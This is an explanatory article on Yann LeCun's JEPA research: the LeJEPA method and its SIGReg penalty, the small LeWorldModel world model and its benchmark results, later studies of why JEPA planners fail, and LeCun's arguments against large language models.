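LeCun's estimate that a world model needs a few thousand GPUs was for large systems. In March 2026, the month AMI Labs announced its funding, he and four colleagues published LeWorldModel, a small world model that trains on a single GPU in a few hours. It prevents collapse with a penalty from LeJEPA, a training method that LeCun and Randall Balestriero published in November 2025.

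Neither LeJEPA nor LeWorldModel is an AMI product. The LeJEPA paper lists its authors' affiliations as Brown University, New York University and Meta's FAIR, and it came out a month before AMI's founders registered the company. The LeWorldModel team came from the Montreal AI institute Mila, the Université de Montréal, New York University, Brown and Samsung's SAIL laboratory. The teams overlap with AMI, though. LeCun chairs the company, LeWorldModel co-author Quentin Le Lidec is a researcher there, and Samsung is an investor.

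### The best distribution for unknown tasks

I-JEPA and V-JEPA avoided collapse with a moving-average target encoder, which works for reasons that researchers only partly understand. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) began instead by asking how embeddings should be distributed when their future uses are unknown. Their answer is an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points centred on zero that is densest in the middle and has the same spread in every direction.

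Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and a linear probe predicts something about the image from a weighted sum of them. Such a probe often includes a penalty on large weights to keep it from fitting noise. The penalty shrinks each weight by the fraction p/(v + p), where p is the penalty's strength and v is that number's variance across images. If p is 0.1 and both variances are 1, each weight shrinks by 9%. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, the first weight shrinks by 5% and the second by 50%. The lopsided embedding is slightly better for a task that depends on the first number and much worse for one that depends on the second. Equal variances are the safer choice when the task is unknown, because they limit the damage in the worst case.

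This argument justifies the spread of the embeddings but not their bell shape. The bell shape comes from a second proof, which covers users who predict by averaging the labels of nearby embeddings. If a point has more neighbours on one side, the average leans towards that side. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for a given total variance, only the isotropic Gaussian minimises the resulting error. They assume that the density of the embeddings is smooth, that the neighbourhoods are small, that new images come from the same distribution as the old ones, and that the quantity to predict is equally likely to change in any direction.

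The last assumption is the most questionable. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) objects that the result protects against the worst possible task, whereas natural tasks have structure that a lopsided embedding can exploit. For instance, most people who classify photographs care more about the animal than the grass. The proofs also cover only the prediction of labels, not planning, which needs the distance between two embeddings to reflect how hard it is to get from one situation to the other.

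### How SIGReg works

SIGReg, short for sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization, is the penalty that pushes embeddings towards this distribution. Testing a distribution in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg projects the embeddings onto many lines and tests the distribution along each one. Each training step goes as follows.

1. The encoder turns a batch of images into embeddings. Balestriero and LeCun recommend at least 128 images.
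2. The program draws random directions, about 1,024 of them, and projects every embedding onto each one. To project (1, −1) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8), it multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results: 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.
3. For each direction, it compares the list of projections with a bell curve that has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and calculates the mismatch.
4. It averages the mismatches over all the directions and adds the result to the prediction error:

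loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × SIGReg.

The weight λ is the main setting to choose, and the recommended value is 0.05.

The comparison in step 3 is a statistical test that Thomas Epps and Lawrence Pulley published in 1983. For N projections x, it calculates

T = N ∫ |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt,

where φ(t) is the average of e^(itx) over the projections, e^(−t²/2) is the value that a perfect bell curve would give, and w(t) gives most weight to small values of t. In practice the program evaluates 17 values of t. If the projections are symmetrical around zero, φ(t) is simply the average of cos(tx).

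This example uses four images, embeddings of two numbers, and only t = 1, where a bell curve gives 0.607. The last two columns show the squared difference from that value.

| Encoder | Embeddings of the four images | Direction (1, 0) | Direction (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Second number copies the first | (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1) | 0.004 | 0.191 |
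| Collapsed | (0, 0) four times | 0.155 | 0.155 |

The collapsed encoder does badly in both directions because its projections are all 0, which makes the average cosine 1, far from 0.607. The encoder that copies its first number looks fine along the direction (1, 0), and the copying shows up only along the slanted direction, so SIGReg needs many directions. Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved in 1936 that if the projections match in every direction, the full distributions match too. No program can check every direction, but SIGReg draws new ones at each step, so coverage grows during training. In one test, 16 directions redrawn at every step worked better than thousands of fixed ones.

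In a realistic batch of 128 embeddings, T is about 52 if they are all zero, compared with about 1 if they are drawn from a true isotropic Gaussian. With λ at 0.05, complete collapse adds about 2.6 to the loss. A useful encoder would have a lower loss even if its predictions were no better than chance, because two unrelated numbers with a variance of 1 have an average squared difference of 2.

SIGReg also detects numbers that are uncorrelated but still carry the same information, which VICReg can miss. The numbers in an isotropic Gaussian are independent, so such a pair would show up in some of the projections. Balestriero and LeCun show that SIGReg becomes VICReg if the test in step 3 checks only the mean and the variance.

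### What LeJEPA removes from earlier recipes

LeJEPA needs no moving-average encoder, and training can adjust the encoder through both sides of the comparison. For images, it doesn't need a predictor either. The program makes two large crops and six small ones from each photograph, and the encoder learns to make all eight embeddings close to the average of the two large crops' embeddings. When Balestriero and LeCun removed the predictor and the moving average from earlier methods, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, but with SIGReg it did not. A moving average still helped slightly with one common type of network. The core of the code is about 50 lines long.

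On images, the simpler method works about as well as the old one. With a frozen encoder, LeJEPA reached 79% on ImageNet, while I-JEPA had reached 79.3%. Balestriero and LeCun also tested encoders on eight other image collections, using all the labels. A LeJEPA encoder with 304 million parameters averaged 79.5% after 100 passes through its training images, compared with 78.5% for an I-JEPA encoder twice as large after 300 passes. An improved version of I-JEPA did better than both, at 80.7%.

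LeJEPA is more convincing as a method that needs little tuning. Balestriero and LeCun trained about 50 small networks on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and all reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy. The training loss also predicted an encoder's later accuracy fairly well, unlike that of recent JEPAs, so researchers can compare encoders without labelled data. On a collection of 11,000 galaxy images, small LeJEPA encoders trained only on galaxies beat DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which had been trained on far larger collections of ordinary photographs.

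Das and Chaudhari found weaknesses in the penalty. They constructed batches of 64-number embeddings that varied in only 32 dimensions and adjusted them to get the best possible SIGReg score. With 256 embeddings per batch, 90% of these batches passed the test as isotropic Gaussian. Larger batches made the collapse easier to detect, but testing more directions did not. Detecting a milder collapse, to 48 dimensions, took batches of 1,024 embeddings. SIGReg thus reliably prevents the complete collapse in the example above, but an encoder could still lose a good part of its capacity without the penalty detecting it.

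They also found that LeJEPA's embeddings do not end up isotropic. The prediction term gives ambiguous images shorter embeddings, but in an isotropic Gaussian an embedding's length is independent of its direction, so the two terms of the loss conflict. Their own penalty, PolarReg, drops that requirement and matched the final accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants on ImageNet in less than a quarter of the training. They note that changing λ shifted LeJEPA's accuracy by up to 7.7 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, in results that Balestriero and LeCun had described as stable.

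### A world model with 15 million parameters

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, applied SIGReg to a model that predicts the results of actions. The encoder has about 5 million parameters and turns each video frame into a single embedding of 192 numbers. The predictor has about 10 million. It receives the embeddings of up to three recent frames, together with the actions taken, and predicts the embedding of the next frame. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce

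‖predicted embedding − actual embedding‖² + λ × SIGReg,

with λ = 0.1 and 1,024 random directions.

The closest earlier model is PLDM, which LeCun also helped to develop. Like LeWorldModel, it learns its encoder and predictor together, but it avoids collapse with a version of VICReg whose loss has seven terms and six adjustable weights. Trying every combination of ten values per weight would take a million training runs, compared with ten for λ. Maes and colleagues tried 256 combinations for PLDM on one task and used the best one for all the others, so PLDM might have done better on those with more tuning.

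LeWorldModel succeeded in more than 80% of attempts at pushing a block for any λ between 0.01 and 0.2. However, λ is not the only setting that matters. During training, the predictor randomly switches off 10% of its internal signals, a common precaution called dropout. The success rate was 96% with 10% dropout, 78% with none, and 85% with 20%.

Each task had its own model, trained without rewards on 10,000 or 20,000 simulator recordings of that task. The planner received a picture of the goal and searched for actions with the cross-entropy method, as V-JEPA 2-AC does. The picture came from 25 steps later in a recording, so the goal was always reachable, and the system had 50 steps to reach it.

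### Success rates and planning speed

Maes and colleagues show most of their success rates in a chart. Two later papers, *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) and *Beyond a single latent space* (2026), give the numbers.

| Task | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through a door to another room | 87% | 97% | 100% |
| Match the pose of a jointed arm | 86% | 78% | 79% |
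| Push a T-shaped block into place | 96% | 78% | 74% |
| Pick up a cube and place it | 74% | Lower than 74% | 86% |

DINO-WM's 74% on the block is for a version that sees only the camera image. The LeWorldModel paper also reports 92% for DINO-WM, probably for a version that is given the pusher's position too. LeWorldModel used only images and did better than both versions. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* reran the published LeWorldModel, which pushed the block into place in only 86% of attempts but still beat DINO-WM on the same two tasks and lost to it on the same two.

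The cube results are less impressive than they look. According to *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a robot arm that does nothing meets the goal in 56% of cases, because the cube often barely moves within 25 steps of a recording. On that basis, LeWorldModel solved about two-fifths of the cases that required action.

LeWorldModel's clearest advantage is speed. The project's website, *LeWorldModel*, reports that it makes a plan in about one second, while DINO-WM takes 47. DINO-WM describes every patch of the image separately, which gives the predictor about 200 times as much to process. When both models had the same computation for planning, LeWorldModel pushed the block into place in 90% of attempts and DINO-WM in 13%. LeWorldModel also did better on the cube, by 74% to 48%, so DINO-WM's lead there depends on using much more computation. PLDM plans about as fast as LeWorldModel,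 which suggests that the speed comes from the compact embedding and not from SIGReg.

SIGReg lets the encoder learn for the task. LeWorldModel works with only one embedding per image, a restriction that had roughly halved DINO-WM's success at pushing the block. DINO-WM's encoder was frozen, but LeWorldModel's learned together with the predictor, so it could keep the information that mattered for predicting the block's movement.

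Two further tests are relevant to LeCun's 2022 design. When LeWorldModel also had to reconstruct the image, its success rate with the block fell from 96% to 86%. A similar change had also harmed DINO-WM. LeCun's method of improving a plan, by calculating how each action affects the cost, succeeded in 26% of attempts with the simplest optimiser and 84% with a good one. The cross-entropy method still did better, at 96%, but the gap was much smaller than in the DINO-WM tests.

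LeWorldModel does worst, relative to its rivals, on the simplest task, a two-room world where only the position of a dot changes. Two numbers describe the whole situation, but SIGReg pushes the embeddings to fill 192 dimensions evenly. Maes and colleagues suspect that this distorts the embeddings. If so, two nearby positions could have embeddings far apart, and the planner would misjudge its distance from the goal. The embedding does contain the dot's position, because a simple probe could recover it almost perfectly.

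### Positions, angles and impossible events

Maes and colleagues also used probes on the other tasks to test which physical quantities the embeddings contain. They measured the correlation between the probes' predictions and the true values, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. For the T-shaped block, a linear probe on LeWorldModel's embeddings reached 0.99 for position and 0.90 for angle, compared with 0.94 and 0.75 for PLDM and slightly higher values for DINO-WM.

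In the robot arm task, LeWorldModel's embeddings captured little about rotation. The probe recovered the cube's position almost perfectly, at 0.997, but hardly recovered its rotation, at 0.06. DINO-WM also did badly on the cube's rotation, but it reached 0.83 on the gripper's rotation, compared with 0.12 for LeWorldModel. A planner that compares LeWorldModel's embeddings could therefore bring the gripper to the right place but leave it facing the wrong way. DINO-WM's encoder was trained on about 124 million images, which may be why it captured the gripper's rotation better.

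Maes and colleagues also borrowed a method from developmental psychology. Babies look longer at events that seem impossible, such as an object vanishing. For a model, surprise is the difference between the embedding it predicted and the embedding of what actually happened. In three of the simulated worlds, the researchers moved objects instantly to random places partway through a recording. LeWorldModel's surprise rose by a statistically significant amount in all three. When an object changed colour, surprise rose less, and not significantly. DINO-WM's surprise did not rise significantly after either change in the cube world.

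This is evidence that LeWorldModel tracks where things are and largely ignores their colour, as LeCun would hope for these tasks. Ignoring colour would be a handicap in others, such as sorting red blocks from blue ones. Teleportation is also an obvious violation of physics, which any model that predicts positions should detect. A harder test would use a ball that rolls through a wall, or a cup that hangs in the air after leaving the table.

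### Why one GPU matters, and what it leaves open

Training V-JEPA 2 took more than a million hours of video and a large company's computers. A doctoral student can train LeWorldModel in an afternoon, change one part and train it again, and other groups can check the results, as several did within months. *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), from Oxford, used SIGReg for teams of agents in the game *StarCraft* but kept the moving-average encoder alongside it.

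Training directly from pixels could also matter to AMI's business. DINO-WM depends on an encoder trained by someone else on photographs, and no such encoder exists for the temperatures and pressures inside an aircraft engine. A method that learns the encoder and the predictor together, from one customer's data and with few settings to adjust, would suit this work. LeJEPA's success with galaxies also suggests that training on specialized data can work, but nobody has yet published a LeWorldModel trained on data from an industrial machine.

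The step from there to a general world model is much larger. LeWorldModel has less than an eightieth as many parameters as V-JEPA 2-AC and its encoder combined. With a larger predictor, its success rate at pushing the block fell from 96% to 87%. The dataset may have been too small for the larger network, but the result gives no evidence that scaling up would help. The largest LeJEPA encoder, with 1.8 billion parameters, trained smoothly, but on still images and without actions.

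The simulated worlds were also too predictable to test the main argument for JEPA. They contain no wind, crowds or passing traffic, so the encoder had almost no unpredictable detail to leave out. Like V-JEPA 2-AC, LeWorldModel has no latent variable. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that it plans only a short way ahead and needs recordings that cover most of what can happen, with every action labelled. They suggest training first on large, varied video collections, as FAIR did with V-JEPA 2, which would take far more than one GPU.

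## What later tests of JEPA found in 2026

LeWorldModel learned simple simulated tasks with little compute. Much of the research since then is about why such models plan well in one setting and fail in another that looks almost the same.

### Which design choices matter for planning

The broadest study, *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is about the predictor. The researchers started from DINO-WM and changed one part at a time. They worked mainly at Meta's FAIR, though Basile Terver has since joined AMI Labs part-time. They posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Like DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC, their models use a frozen encoder, so the study compares ways of predicting and planning and provides little evidence about how to train an encoder.

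The researchers tested each choice separately, then combined the best ones and compared the result with the two earlier models. The figures are percentages except in the last row, which gives a score for how closely the planned actions match those in 16 videos of a real robot arm. The arm did not carry out the plans.

| Test | Best combination | DINO-WM | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated maze | 83.9 | 81.6 | – |
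| Simulated rooms with a wall | 78.8 | 64.1 | – |
| Push a T-shaped block | 70.2 | 66.0 | – |
| Simulated arm, reach a point | 58.2 | 44.8 | – |
| Simulated arm, reach past a wall | 41.6 | 35.1 | – |
| Unfamiliar simulated kitchen, reach | 25.4 | 19.1 | 16.2 |
| Unfamiliar simulated kitchen, place an object | 30.7 | 21.7 | 33.1 |
| Real arm, match the recorded actions (score) | 48.2 | 39.4 | 42.9 |

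The combination usually did best, often by a small margin. The models tested in the kitchen had trained only on Droid's recordings of real robot arms, and all of them failed about two-thirds of the time or more. DINO-WM's success rates were also lower than in its own paper, perhaps partly because Terver and colleagues averaged over several late stages of training.

Predictors worked clearly better with DINOv2 or DINOv3 encoders, which learn from still images, than with the JEPA programme's own encoders, V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2. Terver and colleagues think this is because the DINO encoders separate objects more sharply, so a moving cup changes only a few patches of the embedding. The V-JEPA encoders may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers gave them each frame twice, as a two-frame video without movement, although this worked best of the methods they tried.

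Predictors given two frames did much better than those given one, because a single frame doesn't show speed. Readings of the simulated arm's position also helped. Without them, the arm got close to its goal and then wavered around it, because the last few millimetres of movement hardly changed the image's embedding.

Larger networks did not help in simulation but did help with real recordings, which supports LeCun's plan to train bigger models on real data. The best training method also differed, with training over two steps working best in simulation and training over six working best on Droid. Training a predictor on its own predictions might make its error larger at first but smaller later. Suppose that a predictor adds an error of 1 at every step and multiplies any existing error by 1.2. The total can reach 2.2 after two steps and 26 after ten. If the training raised the new error to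 1.5 but lowered the multiplier to 1.05, the total would be 3.1 after two steps and 19 after ten.

### A proof about LeJEPA

In June 2026, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* described two preprints from late May as the "sharpest technical test yet" of LeCun's approach. LeCun co-authored both, a proof and a benchmark.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that under certain conditions the best possible LeJEPA encoder recovers the variables that determine its input, except that it may rotate or reflect them. Suppose a camera films a cart on rails under a lamp, and the cart's position and the lamp's brightness determine everything in the picture. Under those conditions, the encoder would recover both from the pixels alone, though it might represent position 1 and brightness 2 as (2.2, 0.4). Rotation and reflection preserve the distance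 between any two states, so a planner that minimises the distance to a goal would choose the same actions as one that knew the true position and brightness.

The conditions are strict. The hidden quantities must be independent of each other, and each must follow a bell curve that stays the same over time. From one frame to the next, each quantity z must change according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

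where ρ is between 0 and 1 and η is fresh random noise. The embedding must also have exactly as many numbers as there are hidden quantities.

The argument depends on how strongly each feature correlates with itself from one frame to the next. If ρ is 0.9, a feature equal to the cart's position has a correlation of 0.9 with its value in the next frame. A feature based on the square of the position has a correlation of only 0.81, and one based on the cube about 0.73. LeJEPA pulls the embeddings of related frames together, so distorting the position in such ways raises the training error. The encoder can't lower this error by shrinking all its outputs, because SIGReg fixes their spread.

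Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds whose quantities are independent, stable over time and subject to added noise, the guarantee holds only if those quantities follow bell curves. They checked the proofs in Lean, assuming some standard background results. They first wrote of "a broad class of worlds", according to the paper's repository record, but the current abstract omits "broad".

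On generated data that met the conditions, LeJEPA recovered up to 4,096 hidden quantities almost perfectly, although the largest number required bigger training batches. The more informative experiment used a simulated arm with two joints. With joint angles drawn at random from bell curves, the match between the embedding and the true angles reached 0.95, where 1 is perfect. With recordings of an agent reaching for targets, the match never exceeded 0.5, and plans made in that embedding took less direct routes. An agent with a goal spends much of its time in a few positions, so its joint angles don't follow a bell curve.

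Klindt and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data through nearly random exploration. A laboratory can do this with a robot arm, but an airline won't run an engine at random settings to train a model, and most video shows people acting with a purpose. If the theory holds in practice, much of the data AMI hopes to use is poorly suited to training its models.

A different target distribution might help. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to quantities that lie on a sphere or, like a pair of joint angles, on a torus, the surface of a ring. In its experiments, embeddings preserved the true paths when the target had the same shape as the world and distorted them otherwise. An engineer would then have to know something about that shape in advance, which makes using one target for every task less appealing.

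The planning result also covers only objectives that rotation leaves unchanged, such as the distance to a goal. It doesn't cover a limit on one particular quantity, such as speed, because a rotated embedding can spread that quantity over several numbers. *DSReg* (2026) proposes a penalty that would recover each quantity separately. The proof also leaves out actions, although adding a learned predictor made almost no difference in one small experiment. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) works out conditions under which an action-conditioned JEPA can recover the causes behind its observations, and warns that a model that predicts accurately has not necessarily recovered them.

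### What a change of colour does

The benchmark comes largely from LeWorldModel's team. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) built *stable-worldmodel*, a shared platform for training and testing world models, partly because at least five recent projects had each written their own version of the same planner.

On the standard tasks, planning with LeWorldModel succeeded in 94% of attempts to push the block into place, compared with 75% for a policy that imitated the recordings. With the cube, planning succeeded in 72% of attempts, compared with 84% for the imitation policy.

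The researchers then changed one feature of the block-pushing task at a time without retraining the models. This separate test had lower starting rates, so its results aren't comparable with the 94%.

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
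| Size of the pusher | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

Changing the background colour cut LeWorldModel's success rate from about 50% to 6%, even though the colour has no effect on how a block moves. Part of the reason must be that the training recordings all had the same colours. But a model that had separated the physics of pushing from the look of the picture should have done much better.

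*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) reports a similar weakness on the cube task. LeWorldModel was little affected by changes to the colour of the cube or the arm, but a new background colour or camera angle brought its success rate close to the 48% that random actions achieve. DINO-WM stayed near its normal rate under all of these changes. Its encoder had already been trained on a huge variety of photographs, which suggests that broad training data would fix at least some of the problem.

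Maes and colleagues also found that a model's prediction error is a poor indicator of whether its plan will work. They ran 256 attempts in each of four settings, from familiar recordings to random movements with altered colours and shapes, and the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) proves a limit on planning mistakes that falls as prediction error falls, but the limit depends on the error for the worst-predicted action. The average error can be low even when one action is predicted badly, and a planner that searches thousands of candidates may well find that action.

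Some failures come from how the planner scores plans, not from the model. Vesessook and Yang point out in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that planners often score a plan by its final predicted state but carry out only the first part before planning again. When they scored the state at the end of that first part instead, performance recovered on the block-pushing and two-room tasks.

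### Embeddings that lose the effects of actions

SIGReg stops an encoder from giving every image the same embedding, but it does not ensure that the embedding contains the information a planner needs. *AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls one such failure "causal dynamics information collapse".

When a robot pushes a small block across a patterned table, the pattern and lighting stay the same from one frame to the next, so they are easy to predict. They also differ between recordings, which makes the embeddings varied. An encoder that describes the table in detail and mostly ignores the block can therefore have a low prediction error and a good SIGReg score. But its predictor will return nearly the same embedding for a push to the left as for a push to the right, so the planner can't determine which is better. SIGReg doesn't detect this problem because it measures the embeddings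 as a group, not which action led to which change.

To measure the problem, Qiao and colleagues tried the same 12 action sequences in each of 100 situations in the two-room world. They checked whether actions with very different physical results also had very different predicted embeddings. For LeWorldModel the rank correlation was 0.35, so the model had kept some information about the physical differences, but far from all of it.

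Their repair has two stages:

1. An extra network must work out which actions the robot took, given the current embedding and the change to the next one. The researchers subtract what the network would output if nothing had changed, so that it cannot rely on the current scene alone. The encoder now has to record the effects of actions.
2. They add slight noise to the current image and train the model to predict the same future embedding as before. The encoder could make the noisy and clean versions agree by discarding information, so the extra network stays in place, with its own settings frozen, and continues to penalise the loss of anything it needs.

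The researchers remove the extra network before planning, so the finished model is no larger than LeWorldModel. The rank correlation rose to 0.53. With moderate noise in the camera image, success at pushing the block rose from 15.3% to 81.5%, and success in the two-room world rose from 65.7% to 88.7%. Some improvement would be expected, since the model was trained on noisy images. Its result under a strong change in colour saturation is more impressive, because it was not trained on such changes. It succeeded at pushing the block 62% of the time, against 14% for LeWorldModel.

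With clean images, the gains were small. The repaired model tied with LeWorldModel at 96% on the block and was about a point worse at controlling the two-jointed arm. It was five points better on the cube, but results there varied by about that much between runs. All the tests were in simulation. The first stage is not entirely new, since PLDM already had a term for guessing actions.

*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a closely related failure as "physical representation laziness" and fixes it by training the encoder to output physical quantities. This works only where somebody can measure those quantities. LeCun had suggested something like it in 2022. *Causal-JEPA* instead hides whole objects during training, so that the model must infer each one from the others. This raised its accuracy on "what if" questions by about 20 percentage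 points, and it planned about as well as models based on image patches with 1% as many input features.

These repairs may not be enough for longer plans. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) tests the three usual ways of preventing collapse: a moving-average encoder, a penalty like VICReg's and a Gaussian penalty like SIGReg. With all three, planning failed more often when the goal was further away. At forty steps, it failed in 38 to 52% of trials in a task with a cup and 41 to 76% in one with a cliff, mostly through irreversible mistakes. The embeddings of tipped and upright cups overlapped, so a planner that relies on the distance between embeddings would treat knocking over the cup as a small deviation.

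### An outside comparison with generative models

Meta ran the main direct comparison between a JEPA planner and a video generator, in which V-JEPA 2-AC beat Cosmos. Terver and colleagues cite another Meta result, in which a predictor built on DINOv2 outperformed Cosmos on tests of intuitive physics. Wang and colleagues at China's Academy of Military Sciences offer an outside view, as they have no apparent stake in either method.

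A survey of 200 works compared generators with JEPAs, using the capabilities of a conventional simulator as the standard. According to the survey, a generator's strength is that people and software can inspect its output directly, while a JEPA's is that it predicts and plans efficiently. The survey also describes the approaches as converging, as developers borrow parts from each. It favours neither on accuracy. It counts which capabilities researchers worked on, and cautions that this measures attention, not success. Of the 200 works, 62.5% made a main contribution to controllability and only 17% to physics.

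Terver and colleagues acknowledge that generators have the advantage of being able to produce several different futures, whereas the JEPA planners in their study make a single prediction. This limitation matters little in the simulated tasks, where each action has one definite result, but it could be serious in traffic. A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same recordings, network size and planning time, and would include situations with several possible outcomes.

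### Good and bad views

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) argues that predicting the next word is an inefficient way to learn a representation of the world. The paper lists AMI Labs among its authors' affiliations.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues earlier proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as models grow, those trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in the same way. For example, a language model trained only on text might place "beach" close to "sea" and far from "office", much as an image model does with photographs. Balestriero and LeCun set out to prove when this must happen.

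Their answer depends on the pairs of inputs that a JEPA learns to match. They call two observations of the same scene good views. For example, one person might describe a photograph as "a man fixing a bicycle" and another as "someone repairing a bike outside". The captions describe the same scene but share few words, so an encoder can match them only by representing what is happening. Bad views are two altered copies of one observation, such as the first caption with different words hidden in each copy. The encoder can match those partly by their wording, which is not in the photograph.

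The theorem is that JEPAs trained separately on images, text or any other kind of data learn the same embedding, apart from a rotation, if their pairs connect the same states of the world. In the short proof, a photograph and a caption are two ways of labelling the same scene. If the pairs also match, the two training problems are identical except for the labels.

It requires that:

- the world has a finite number of states;
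- each observation identifies its state completely;
- the different kinds of data have the same pattern of pairs;
- training finds the best possible solution with unlimited data;
- that solution is unique apart from rotation.

Balestriero and LeCun prove that the last condition holds for a simpler penalty if a further mathematical condition is met, but they only assume that it holds for SIGReg. Real captions violate the second condition, because a caption like "a man fixing a bicycle" fits millions of photographs. When the pairs differ, another theorem limits how far apart the embeddings can be, and this limit held in all 300 small artificial worlds they tried.

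They also show that next-word prediction has the form of a JEPA whose two views are the start of a document and its continuation. These are bad views because both share the author's style. They acknowledge that applying their theory to language models is heuristic, so the case rests on experiments.

The main measure uses 1,024 pictures with their captions. For each pair, it finds the ten nearest pictures according to an image model, usually DINOv2, and the ten nearest captions according to a text model, then counts how many belong to the same pairs. The score is the average fraction that match, so an average of two in ten gives .2. Chance gives about .01.

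Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders on descriptions of up to 940 million web images. An encoder trained with good views scored .109 after 21.6 million training samples. Next-word prediction on the same collection needed 900 million samples to reach .111, which is about 42 times as many samples and about 14 times as many words. After 900 million samples, an encoder with 109 million parameters trained with good views reached .184, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored .154.

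The 42-fold figure is the fairer comparison because both methods learned from the same texts. The good-view encoder's training also used information about which texts described the same image, but in a smaller experiment, training next-word prediction on pairs of captions hardly helped. The comparison with Qwen is less fair because Qwen learned from text of every kind, while the small encoder trained almost entirely on descriptions of visible things. An image-captioning model wrote two of the three texts for each image.

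Alignment with an image model also doesn't measure general ability. Qwen2.5-72B can write a program, translate a contract or explain a tax rule, but these skills wouldn't raise its score because they don't appear in photographs. The text JEPA has the record score, although it cannot write a sentence and fewer than two neighbours in ten match. The result is good evidence that well-chosen pairs teach a text encoder about visual scenes efficiently, but it doesn't show whether the same method could replace a language model.

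A more basic limit for AMI is that the analysis covers only JEPAs that compare two embeddings directly. Balestriero and LeCun say explicitly that it does not cover the learned predictors of world models, which often take an action as input. They also note that the theory treats a camera's viewpoint as a distraction, since captions rarely mention it, whereas a robot must keep track of where its camera is. An encoder that discards everything two views don't share could lose information needed for control, which is similar to the problem AVL-JEPA tries to fix.

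The experiments also suggest that LeJEPA is less stable than its reputation implies. In the smaller caption experiments, 3 of 36 runs with the standard SIGReg weight collapsed abruptly, as did runs with every other weight tested. Limiting the size of each training step prevented most of the collapses.

### What remains untested at scale

Terver and colleagues found that larger models planned better on real recordings, but their encoders were frozen. Maes, Qiao and their colleagues trained the encoder and the predictor together, but only on simulated tasks. None of them trained both together on a large, varied collection of real video with actions, which a general world model built like LeWorldModel would need. It is therefore unknown whether SIGReg would keep the right information when trained on such data, or whether fixes such as AVL would still be necessary.

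Their planners also lack LeCun's latent variable for uncertain outcomes, but researchers are working on longer plans. *CriticJEPA* (2026) cites two papers on hierarchical planning that Wancong Zhang, LeCun and others released in April and October. Planning at several levels in a small set of tasks is still far from LeCun's example of planning a commute to the office.

Good views have been tested on a large scale only for text. For images, Balestriero and LeCun tested them on 7,000 short video clips, pairing different frames of the same clip. Images and text aligned best when both had good views, scoring .067, compared with .039 when neither did. But the image encoder was far weaker than DINOv2, and they left training a larger one to future work.

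## LeCun's case against language models after a year of progress

AMI Labs depends on JEPA working at a much larger scale and on its competitors' large language models falling short. If those models reach human-level intelligence first, a company founded to replace them will have far less to offer.

LeCun has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, but he treats their usefulness as a separate question. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble records him agreeing that today's models are useful and have a market, but flatly rejecting the idea that they lead there. In March 2026 he told WIRED that LLMs were "becoming really good at generating code", but that extending them to human level was "complete nonsense".

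In a conversation with Manyika published in *Dædalus*, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. In April he said that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human intelligence, but would not have reached it (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He also thinks current systems are far behind animals in understanding the physical world and planning.

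People often attribute stronger claims to LeCun than he makes, such as that language models have stopped improving. He encourages this with remarks like "AI sucks", as he said in the Brown lecture. His supporters also overstate his evidence. After LeCun and Balestriero published their October paper on representations, an AI influencer declared that LeCun had been right (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*), but the paper did not measure general ability.

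His definition of a language model is less clear. In a video clip that circulated in November 2026, he says training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. That may be true, but leading developers also train their models on images and sound, and use reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. In *Dædalus* he says systems which search among many candidate answers are "no longer pure LLMs". If he excludes every successful system from the category, no result can refute his claim about LLMs. AMI's strategy depends on the broader claim that systems built around language models will also fall short.

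### How his wording has changed

In March 2024, LeCun listed four abilities that intelligent systems need: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said LLMs had none of these, or only in a very primitive form. He said they "can't really reason" and "certainly can't plan", and compared them to a distracted person who answers a question automatically.

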